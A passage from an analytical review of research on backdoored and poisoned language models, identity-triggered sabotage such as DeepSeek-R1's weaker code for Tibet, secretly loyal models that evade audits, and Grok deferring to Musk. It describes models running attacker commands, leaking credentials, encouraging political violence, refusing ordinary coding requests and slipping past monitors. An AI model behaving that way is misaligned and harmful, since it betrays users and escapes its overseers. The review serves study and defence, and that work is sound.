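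Models trained without the poisoned data never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of samples when the trigger was absent, and after pretraining they scored within a point of the unpoisoned models on general tests. A customer who checked only ordinary performance would have had no reason to suspect the poisoning.

After fine-tuning, the backdoor also worked about as well on trigger examples that were absent from the poisoned data (92.0 percent success) as on those that were in it (92.2 percent). The largest model had evidently learned a general pattern, but all the examples contained the same company's name, so the model was matching text rather than identifying whose computer it was on.

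Hu and colleagues instead used an arbitrary string of characters as the trigger and placed it in material attached to an unrelated task. The largest model's success rate was then only 10.5 percent. An ordinary-looking trigger was both harder to notice and more effective.

Microsoft published two works on compromised agents in November 2026. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that frontier AI agents could detect the anomalous edits.

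### How much survives retraining

Zhan and colleagues tested whether further training by a customer would remove a model's backdoor. They used three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, in which a phrase in the code made the agent send login credentials to an attacker. As an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned the models on successful software tasks and then applied reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues used similar stages but added training on human preferences between them.

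| Model | Trigger | Attempts per test | Success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Sign of one company's computers | 32 | Low | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | Phrase in code | 1 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | Phrase in code | 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | Phrase in code | 1 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

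Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in Zhan's study, but in Hu's it made the backdoor show in the model's behavior. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Clean fine-tuning taught the model this format, which it needed to deliver the payload. A test of the pretraining checkpoint could therefore miss the backdoor.

The final percentages are closer than they look because Zhan and colleagues allowed one attempt per test, while Hu and colleagues allowed 32. An agent with a 7 percent chance of misbehaving on each attempt would misbehave at least once in 32 attempts about 90 percent of the time. An attacker who can try many times could therefore still use the backdoor that remained in Zhan's largest model after fine-tuning.

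Reinforcement learning changed little in either study. Each of Zhan's percentages comes from 100 tests, so a move from 7 to 8 percent is a difference of one test and isn't meaningful. When the researchers placed the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but the 7-billion-parameter model's stayed at 2 percent. The researchers leave open whether the increase would recur. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing its tasks, and if the trigger never appears in those tasks, the payload never reduces the agent's reward.

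Planting Zhan's backdoor made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at solving software problems, which might have given the backdoor away. The model solved 101 of 300 standard problems beforehand and 20 afterwards, and later training did not restore the lost ability. A buyer who knew how the original performed would notice the drop at once. The two smaller models had solved none of the problems beforehand, so they offer no comparison. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares for the customer's retraining can make far more of a backdoor survive it, which is a reason not to treat their low survival figures as an upper limit.

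Bouger and colleagues studied removal more directly, using six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, each with its own three-word trigger. The payloads were harmless and easy to score: a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, one of two fixed sentences, and text all in capitals or all in lower case. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which an ordinary continuation followed that backdoor's trigger.

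In many cases, removing one backdoor weakened others that the training had not targeted. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. The exceptions were the two fixed-sentence backdoors, whose success rates stayed close to 100 percent when other kinds of backdoor were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal carries over when two removals change the model's internal activity in similar ways.

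They propose a defence based on this result. A developer could deliberately plant some known backdoors, then train them away in the hope of removing unknown ones too. The idea is appealing because the defender wouldn't need to know the attacker's trigger. But the fixed sentences show that a backdoor can resist removal, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't tell whether it will. The eight triggers were also all phrases of the same form, planted by the same team in mostly the same way, and an attacker's backdoor could differ in all of these respects.

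As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained the same models on clean text with no triggers in it, which had no effect on the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues found that clean data removed most of a backdoor, but they trained for much longer and on the same kind of software tasks in which the trigger would appear. Bouger's control was a short run on general web text. This may explain the different results, though neither study tested it. Clarke and colleagues reported in November 2026 that adding more clean data can fail to dilute a planted behaviour, so it is not a dependable remedy.

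Fine-tuning on a customer's own data could be unusually useful for removing a backdoor triggered by that customer's identity. An agency's documents and code are likely to include its name, its project titles and its staff's way of writing, paired with ordinary good answers. This resembles Bouger's removal method, in which the trigger appears and nothing bad follows. A vendor's general fine-tuning data would contain almost no such examples. The agency's data would have to cover the situations in which the payload appears, and even then the training might only partly erode the backdoor, as Zhan found. None of these studies tested whether fine-tuning on a customer's own data removes an identity-triggered backdoor.

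### The same mechanism as access control

Some researchers want models to treat people differently. Under the general rule in *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model returns a special response *U(x)* if the input *x* contains the trigger, and its normal response *f(x)* otherwise. The rule describes an ordinary backdoor when *U* is malicious, but Li and colleagues use it for behaviour that the model's owner wants and can disclose.

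One of their four applications is access control, in which a model gives fuller medical answers when the system prompt contains a credential, and otherwise gives a disclaimer and refers the user elsewhere. They tested the applications on four models with 7 to 13 billion weights and report that the conditional behaviour worked well without harming normal performance. They also cite earlier proposals for a key that gives authorised users a model's full knowledge, passwords that unlock hidden capabilities, and "wake words" that stop outsiders from using a company's fine-tuned model.

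These systems check for a credential, which doesn't establish who is using it. Anyone who copies the credential gets access, so it seems safer to do the check in an ordinary login system that decides which requests reach the model. The proposals also matter to auditors, because they show that a model that answers doctors and the public differently hasn't necessarily been sabotaged. The auditor needs to know whether the developer intended and disclosed the difference.

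### From phrases and small models to real users

There is little direct evidence about triggers based on identity. Hu and colleagues used a trigger that indicates who owns a computer, and Haselhorst and colleagues built a test model that responds to users who say they work for the federal government. Das and colleagues used topics as well as specific words as triggers. The trigger is a stated year in *Sleeper Agents* and Betley's Terminator example, and a phrase in Zhan's and Bouger's experiments.

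Even the two cases closest to identity use explicitly stated evidence. None of these experiments planted a behaviour that depends on a model guessing someone's nationality or age from the way they write. Models often get such guesses wrong, so the figures above probably overstate how well such a backdoor would work.

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are at greater risk. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and in Hu's experiment, success rose with every increase in size. Anthropic and two British institutes found that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Zhan's results show no such trend, since the 7-billion-weight model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one.

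Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but say that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. Their largest model has 4 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens of text. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on about 150 times as much in pretraining alone, then went through a mid-training stage that Hu's models did not. Hu and colleagues don't know how that stage would affect a backdoor.

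Their payload was also a single fixed command, which a monitor could look for. They did not show that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each project it works on. The models in *Sleeper Agents* did write exploitable code, but the researchers trained that behaviour into them directly, which takes access that an insider might have and an outsider who posts documents on the web would not.

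## Do released models already treat users differently?

Released models already treat users differently, even where nobody has found signs of tampering. Researchers have measured changes in refusals, code correctness and writing quality when a prompt mentions who the user is or is written in less fluent English. Most of these differences are small, but auditors looking for a planted behaviour have to tell it apart from them.

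### Code for Tibet

The published result that looks most like an identity-conditioned backdoor concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested whether R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

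CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful coding assistant and usually added a phrase about the customer. Some phrases named a type of organisation, such as a financial institution. Others named a place or group, such as Taiwan or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and many prompts combined the two. These details were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent each task five times under each of 121 wordings of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

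The researchers ran R1's published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own app or API could not have affected the answers. A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A person also scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and measured against those scores, the second model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16 percent for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's rate was ordinary. It rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent in relative terms, or 8.2 percentage points.

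In one example, R1 wrote a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly in the code and produced invalid PHP, though its response described the code as following PayPal's best practices. Without the added phrase, it wrote a secure version. In a follow-up, R1 built a web app for Uyghurs with an administrator's panel that anyone could open. Every repeat had severe flaws, and 35 percent of the apps protected passwords badly or not at all. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws, but this comparison is looser than the main experiment because CrowdStrike put several triggers in the Uyghur prompt.

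R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In the refused cases, R1 planned the program in detail in the reasoning it writes before answering, then answered with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals must come from the weights, since no outside filter was present.

### How strong is the headline figure?

Fifty tasks with five attempts each give 250 answers per wording. If those answers are independent, a standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

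z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

Here 0.231 is the average of the two rates. A z of 2.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 percent of the time.

CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with the plain one. Even if none had a real effect, about three or four should reach this level by luck. The Tibet result would be respectable evidence if it came from the only phrase tested, but a simple correction for 120 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0004, and the Tibet figure is far above that.

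The choice of baseline matters too. The Washington Post had described the experiment on 16 September 2025, according to Stratfor's *DeepSeek's Chatbot Writes Code With More Security Flaws for Politically Sensitive Groups* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* includes a long extract with two figures that are missing from CrowdStrike's November report. Code for industrial control systems was flawed 22.8 percent of the time when the request mentioned no place or group, and 42.1 percent of the time when it said Islamic State would be running the systems. The 22.8 percent figure is a fairer baseline for the Tibet request, because the two requests differ only in the mention of Tibet. The figures may come from a different run than those in the November report, so the comparisons below are approximate.

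| Code for an industrial control system | Flawed | Baseline | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based in Tibet | 27.2% | 19% (no added phrase) | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Based in Tibet | 27.2% | 22.8% (control system, no place or group) | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Run by Islamic State | 42.1% | 22.8% (control system, no place or group) | 4.6 | 0.000004 |

About half of the headline increase therefore seems to come from the words "industrial control system", and chance could easily explain the rest. The Islamic State result is much stronger, and the clearest in the experiment. R1 refused 61 percent of requests for that group, so the 42.1 percent figure may be based on only about 98 answers. Even then, z is about 3.6, just above the corrected threshold. But Western models also refuse to help Islamic State, so this result has less to do with Chinese politics than the others do.

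The independence assumption is a simplification. Five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the 250 answers provide less information than 250 independent ones would. But the same 50 tasks appear under every wording, so a task-by-task comparison would remove the differences in difficulty between tasks. A test on the full data could therefore give a stronger or weaker result.

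This doesn't affect the finding on refusals, since a jump from almost none to 45 percent is far too large to be luck. CrowdStrike's broader claim that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet lead to significantly less secure code could also still be true. The published lists of phrases yield exactly 121 wordings if each place or group appears with 12 types of customer and the 13 named organisations appear alone. On that reading, CrowdStrike has 3,000 answers mentioning Tibet, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points even after correcting for eight places and groups. It did not publish the combined rate for each place or group, or say how it allowed for multiple comparisons. Uren suspected that the report had picked out its most egregious results, and wondered how R1 did for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts.

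### A failed replication

In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz described work with Aditya Singh on the same question. They tried four approaches with R1 and found that the trigger phrases had no noticeable effect on the security of its code.

The first approach repeated CrowdStrike's test with two of its triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five attempts each. The second replaced the five-point score with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw. In the third, gersonkroiz and Singh checked whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general. R1 solved the problems normally and refused only when the prompt linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The last approach used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests from Meta and CrowdStrike, and scored the code with a conventional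 scanning program instead of a language model.

These attempts were too small to settle the matter. With 100 answers per wording, the first had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent at the usual significance threshold. The last had about a 64 percent chance if its baseline was similar. The judge in the first approach also rated 85 percent of R1's code vulnerable with no trigger, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the answers thought the judge was right. According to the post, CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and the post's own team had no background in security.

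DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The article quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that people had worried about this kind of behaviour "largely without evidence".

### Sabotage, side effect or uneven data

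CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese rules requiring AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and that R1 may have learned in the process to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad things. Those associations could then affect unrelated work, including code. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject unexpectedly makes a model behave badly on others.

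Later work makes CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it. In one experiment, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned another DeepSeek model, V3.1, on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good conduct. Whatever the mixture, the resulting models appeared well behaved in a standard evaluation. When given a system prompt about coding, they produced misaligned answers, and models whose training mixture contained more insecure code produced more of them. So a model can acquire a context-dependent fault that nobody designed as a backdoor. But this experiment tested whether training on insecure code leads to misaligned answers, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to insecure code.

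*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about subjects sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from the baseline models, most of them Western, on the Chinese questions but not on the American ones. The copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not differ significantly on either set. An auditor who tests R1 therefore needs to record which copy was tested and who served it.

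Researchers have also looked for the source of this behavior inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in R1 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and another in Alibaba's Qwen3. The study tested the influence of these patterns by strengthening and weakening them while the models answered 30 political questions, but it did not examine code.

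The Washington Post's report, as quoted on Slashdot, offered three possible explanations. R1 might be sabotaging work under government directives. Its training data might include worse code from regions such as Tibet, perhaps because less experienced programmers wrote it. Or the model might infer on its own that a rebellious region should get flawed code. Several Slashdot readers suggested a more mundane explanation, that any irrelevant detail distracts a model. One suggested that a phrase about the crew of a Monty Python film might worsen the code as much as one about Falun Gong.

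Some readers of CrowdStrike's report were quicker to infer intent. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese models act on the party line as well as repeating it. It says the vulnerabilities appeared only after R1 had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike's report describes such a late change for refusals, not for security flaws. FDD also recommends that Congress ban Chinese models from government devices and critical infrastructure. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but CrowdStrike's experiment doesn't establish that the flaws were intentional.

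### Nationality, gender and experience

A larger experiment on code used less contentious identities. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming puzzles, each with a neutral prompt and with 18 descriptions of the developer asking. The descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. The team had tried five ways of presenting this information and chose the one that most reliably showed up in the models' answers, so the results probably overstate what happens in normal use.

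Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6 percent of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0 percent when the prompt described the developer. All 18 descriptions lowered its score, but only the drop to 64.0 percent for the Indian, non-binary junior developer was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's code for junior developers also scored markedly lower on a standard index of how easy code is to maintain. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because Gemini often added greetings or comments in the developer's presumed language, and extra lines can affect the index.

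OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, solved more puzzles with every description than with the neutral prompt. Its score rose from 36.7 percent to an average of 41.2 percent, and all 18 increases were significant. Unfinished answers likely explain most of the increase. GPT-OSS ran out of space before finishing its answer on 275 puzzles with the neutral prompt, but on only about 203 with the average description. The published percentages match counts out of all 1,055 puzzles, so unfinished answers apparently counted as wrong. Among finished answers, the gap shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to about 1.4.

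Gupta and colleagues found no systematic link between these descriptions and security flaws, but this is weak evidence that none exists. A scanning program flagged only 40 issues in Gemini's roughly 20,000 answers, about two per description, all of low severity. It flagged 916 in GPT-OSS's code, with 34 to 71 for each description and 48 for the neutral prompt. If the flags were independent, most of these counts would fall between about 34 and 62 by chance, so 71 is rather high, though one badly written program can account for several flags.

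The puzzles also resemble programming competition problems, which seldom involve passwords, payments or databases, whereas CrowdStrike chose its tasks for their security risks. The two studies used different models and groups of people too, so the absence of a pattern in one does not refute the pattern found in the other.

### Saying who you are and sounding like it

Work on unequal treatment of users predates both studies. In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of the user. All three models were less accurate for users who had less education, had weaker English or came from outside the United States. They also withheld information from these users more often and gave them more condescending answers. The researchers called this "targeted underperformance", a term that describes an effect on particular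 groups and does not imply that anyone intended it.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked whether such effects depend on what users say about themselves or on how they write. They had two open models complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction was written in African American English, Singapore English or standard English, with no claim about identity.

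Google's Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White. When dialect was the only cue to identity, its refusals fell almost to zero. Haq and Saldías call this drop a "dialect jailbreak" and attribute it to safety training that reacts to explicit keywords. The other model tested, Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so these results come from a single model.

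The paper's audit of the refusals suggests a more ordinary cause for part of the difference. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. In the rest, the model failed to complete the sentence in some other way, such as asking for the full prompt. The stated Black profile produced 630 of these evasions, African American English 116, standard English without a profile 95, and Singapore English 16. The stated White and Singaporean profiles together account for the remaining 848. Any personal introduction seems to have made the model more likely to misread the task, with a Black one having the largest effect. That larger effect is still unequal treatment, and the 7.5-point gap measures it.

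Most users rarely state their identity, so prompts that state one are a poor guide to how a model treats them. Tests of identity triggers have the same problem. The dialect prompts are not quite realistic either, because the researchers wrote them with a language model's help and changed only the instruction.

Fluency affects answers too. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real requests written in Chinese into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. Skill covered five aspects, including content, vocabulary and spelling, each on a four-point scale. Each additional point on an aspect was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

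The models did not copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but disorganised prompts tended to get disorganised answers. Part of this is hard to attribute to the models, because a vague request contains less information and a human assistant would also do worse with it. Zhou and colleagues used an automated judge whose scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55), so small effects on individual aspects are uncertain.

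A model may also make assumptions about users who have revealed nothing about themselves. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to guess the gender, race, income, location and education of people who had written neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. Several models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-4, guessed nearly every time, and the usual guesses were male, White, well off, urban and educated. GPT-5 almost always declined. As in Zaman and Garimella's study, the models were asked to guess, but Panda and colleagues also found that an inferred identity can change the answer that follows.

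### Why a difference does not reveal intent

Suppose that an auditor confirms, with plenty of data, that a model writes worse code for one group. Whether this points to sabotage depends on how much better sabotage predicts the result than the alternatives do. In terms of probability, the odds of sabotage against an innocent cause after the test are the odds before it, multiplied by

P(result | sabotage) / P(result | innocent cause)

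If political training and deliberate sabotage would both make R1's code for Tibet somewhat worse, this ratio is close to 1, and the result barely changes the odds. More prompts would make the auditor more confident that the difference exists, but they would change the ratio only if they tested something for which the two explanations predict different results.

Some of CrowdStrike's details count against a deliberate backdoor. Someone trying to slip flaws into Falun Gong's software probably wouldn't want the model to refuse 45 percent of its requests, because refusals warn the target. The attack would also be unreliable. A rise in insecure answers from 19 to 27.2 percent means that about one in ten answers that would otherwise have been secure became insecure, while the planted behaviours in the best-known experiments often appeared in most triggered tests. The high rate for Islamic State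 also fits a general association with bad things better than a list of Beijing's opponents.

These points favour CrowdStrike's explanation, but a careful saboteur could produce the same pattern. An insider who knew that models already vary by a few percentage points might choose a payload with an effect of about that size, which an auditor would attribute to ordinary bias. Small, irregular effects therefore can't establish whether a model has been sabotaged.

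One model can also contain both intended and unintended differences, so the developer's purpose has to be established separately for each behaviour. DeepSeek may well have wanted R1 to avoid Falun Gong without ever considering how that would affect the code it wrote. Uren similarly notes that ideology can have unexpected results, citing Grok's flattering claims about its owner, Elon Musk.

The cause may not matter much to a customer deciding whether to use a model. Insecure code is equally dangerous whether or not someone planned it, and CrowdStrike's advice to test a coding assistant in the setting where it will work applies either way. A regulator or an employer has more reason to care, because sabotage calls for investigating the people involved, rather than just the better training that would address a side effect. Investigators would need the training data, records of who changed it,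 and the instructions those people were following. DeepSeek has released R1's weights but not its training data.

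## How does a secret loyalty differ from a backdoor?

A secret loyalty is defined by whose interests a model's misbehaviour serves, whereas a backdoor's trigger determines for whom the model misbehaves. An investigator who finds the trigger may therefore still not know who gains from the sabotage. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users being told. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

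The two questions can have any combination of answers, as these invented cases show.

| Who gets the misbehaviour | It serves a particular actor | It serves nobody in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Certain users | Security holes in one ministry's code, for a foreign intelligence service | Damaged files for users in one country, as a protest |
| All users | Advice that quietly favours one company's products | Random errors planted by an employee with a grudge |

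The protest resembles the node-ipc case. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also distinguishes loyalty to a person, organisation or office from an ideology an extremist might plant.

The same essay describes a form of loyalty in which the model works harder, or ignores its usual restrictions, when it thinks a request comes from the principal. That would also be an identity-conditioned backdoor, but one that benefits the user and harms other people.

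A loyalty can also be open. If a developer publishes rules instructing its model to favour the developer, customers can object or go elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical defences.

### How broad is the trigger, and how free is the model?

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues use to describe secret loyalties. The first, activation breadth, ranges from a loyalty that activates only on a narrow trigger the attacker defined to one where the model continuously assesses its situation. The second, action-space breadth, ranges from a single action chosen in advance to whatever action the model judges best.

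| Example | What activates it | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan's coding agents | A phrase in the code | One fixed action |
| Hu's coding agents | Text found on one company's computers | One fixed command |
| Hypothetical assistant in a government codebase | Varied clues about the customer | Flaws suited to each project |
| Hypothetical loyalty with a password | A password | Whatever the model thinks will help the principal |
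| Hypothetical general loyalty | The model's own judgement, at any time | Whatever the model thinks will help the principal |

An identity-conditioned backdoor usually falls near the narrow end of the first dimension, because the attacker chose the target in advance. An employer's name in a system prompt is almost as specific a trigger as a secret phrase. A model that has to recognise its customer from scattered comments and file names needs a broader condition. An identity-conditioned backdoor could fall anywhere on the second dimension, from a single command to sabotage the model plans itself.

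An auditor who happens to trigger a fixed payload can recognise it the next time, but if a model chooses its own actions, two actions serving the same loyalty may have nothing visible in common except who benefits. Loyalties activated by a password combine a narrow trigger with a wide choice of actions, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes them as very hard for audits to catch.

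### Models that favoured one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger describe building what they call the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. They altered three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. The researchers intended it to refuse extremists who supported anyone else, and to behave as an ordinary assistant the rest of the time.

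The condition is evidence about the user's views, so this behaviour also fits the definition of an identity-conditioned backdoor. The user isn't the intended victim, though, because the behaviour would benefit the politician and harm the politician's opponents.

Lamerton and Roger tested the models on new conversations, written by a different language model from the ones that wrote the training examples. About 70 percent of the 200 conversations that met the condition activated the behaviour, whatever the model's size. In another 200, the user mentioned the right politician but the condition was absent, and the behaviour appeared three to five times. When the user was an extremist who supported a different politician, it appeared once in 100 conversations with the smallest model and never with the two larger ones. A language model judged the answers. It agreed with human labels in 45 of 50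 cases, and all five errors were false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger gave the middle-sized model an ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase as its trigger and a fixed sentence as its payload. It worked nearly every time and took far less training. They attribute the difference to the loyalty's more complicated payload. But the loyalty's trigger was also more complicated, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the loyalty harder to learn.

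### What the auditors found

The researchers then audited the models using only their answers, and varied how much the auditor knew. In one set of tests, they tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the start of a confession for it to complete, and collected 30 answers per model with each technique. In the other set, Petri, an automated auditing program, held 20 conversations with each model at each level of auditor knowledge. The table combines the results for the three models.

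| What the auditor knew | Five techniques: answers revealing the loyalty | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | No reliable difference from unaltered models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | No reliable difference |
| The activating condition | 0 of 450 | No reliable difference |
| The politician | 21 of 450 | Little difference |
| Both the politician and the condition | Closer to direct elicitation than an audit | Loyal behaviour in 26 of 60 |

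Knowing the condition without the politician didn't help auditors, probably because the models were so selective. If an auditor poses as an extremist but names the wrong politician, the model refuses, as it was trained to.

Even the last row is weaker evidence of detection than it looks. When Petri had full information, the smallest altered model behaved loyally in 8 of 20 conversations, but the unaltered model of the same size gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20. Small models often help with harmful requests regardless of who benefits, so an auditor has to check whether a model favors one politician over comparable ones. In such a test, using the five techniques with full information, the middle-sized model gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for the chosen politician and 4 to 8 percent of the time for four alternatives.

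These samples are small, as Lamerton and Roger acknowledge. A technique with a 5 percent chance of exposing the loyalty in each answer would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in five. The zeros are more persuasive together, across five techniques and three models. They also count against a guess in Forethought's January 2026 research note that black-box audits at the time could "probably" catch a secret loyalty.

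Kwon and colleagues argue that having a specific principal makes a secret loyalty easier to defend against, because defenders can test for loyalty to particular actors. There may be fairly few plausible principals. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training systems is included.

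The number of tests still grows quickly, because the auditor must pair each principal with each possible condition. With 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an audit needs 50,000 conversations for 25 principals and four million for 2,000 principals. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

An organisation that fears being the target of an identity-conditioned backdoor can start testing more easily, because it can check how a model treats its own name, staff and code without guessing who might have planted a backdoor.

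### Checking the training data

Monitoring the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random samples from each mixture by how concerning they were. The loyalty still activated in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of suitable test conversations.

| Poisoned share of the data | Samples with the highest concern rating | Of these, poisoned |
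|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person who read only the top-rated samples would have found a poisoned one in every mixture. The poisoned samples openly encouraged political violence, and the researchers argue in an online account of the work that finding just one should be enough to start an investigation.

A real developer might find poisoned data harder to catch. In each group of 100 samples, the monitor gave two harmless conversations the top rating. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms, although better instructions for the monitor could reduce the number. A random sample would also probably miss a very rare poisoned conversation, so the developer would have to screen every conversation. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to make poisoned data look harmless.

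### A loyalty that rarely appeared elsewhere

The loyalty was much less reliable outside the researchers' own test conversations. Given full details of the politician and the condition, Petri triggered the loyalty in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three main models. It triggered the loyalty in three of 300 conversations with the models trained on the diluted data.

The audits may therefore have failed partly because there was little to find. A behaviour that seldom appears in an auditor's conversations might seldom appear in a real user's either, which would make it hard to detect but also of little use to the politician. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more reliable. They also think a loyalty that generalises better might be easier to detect, so attackers may have to give up some secrecy to gain influence.

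### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, the widely used chatbot Grok seemed to defer to Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's stance before giving an opinion.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched Musk's posts on X, noted that his stance could provide context "given his influence", and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". Willison then asked whom "one" should support, and got a long comparison of both sides.

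The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion, free speech and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango. The system prompt didn't mention Musk's views and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance nobody had intended this behavior.

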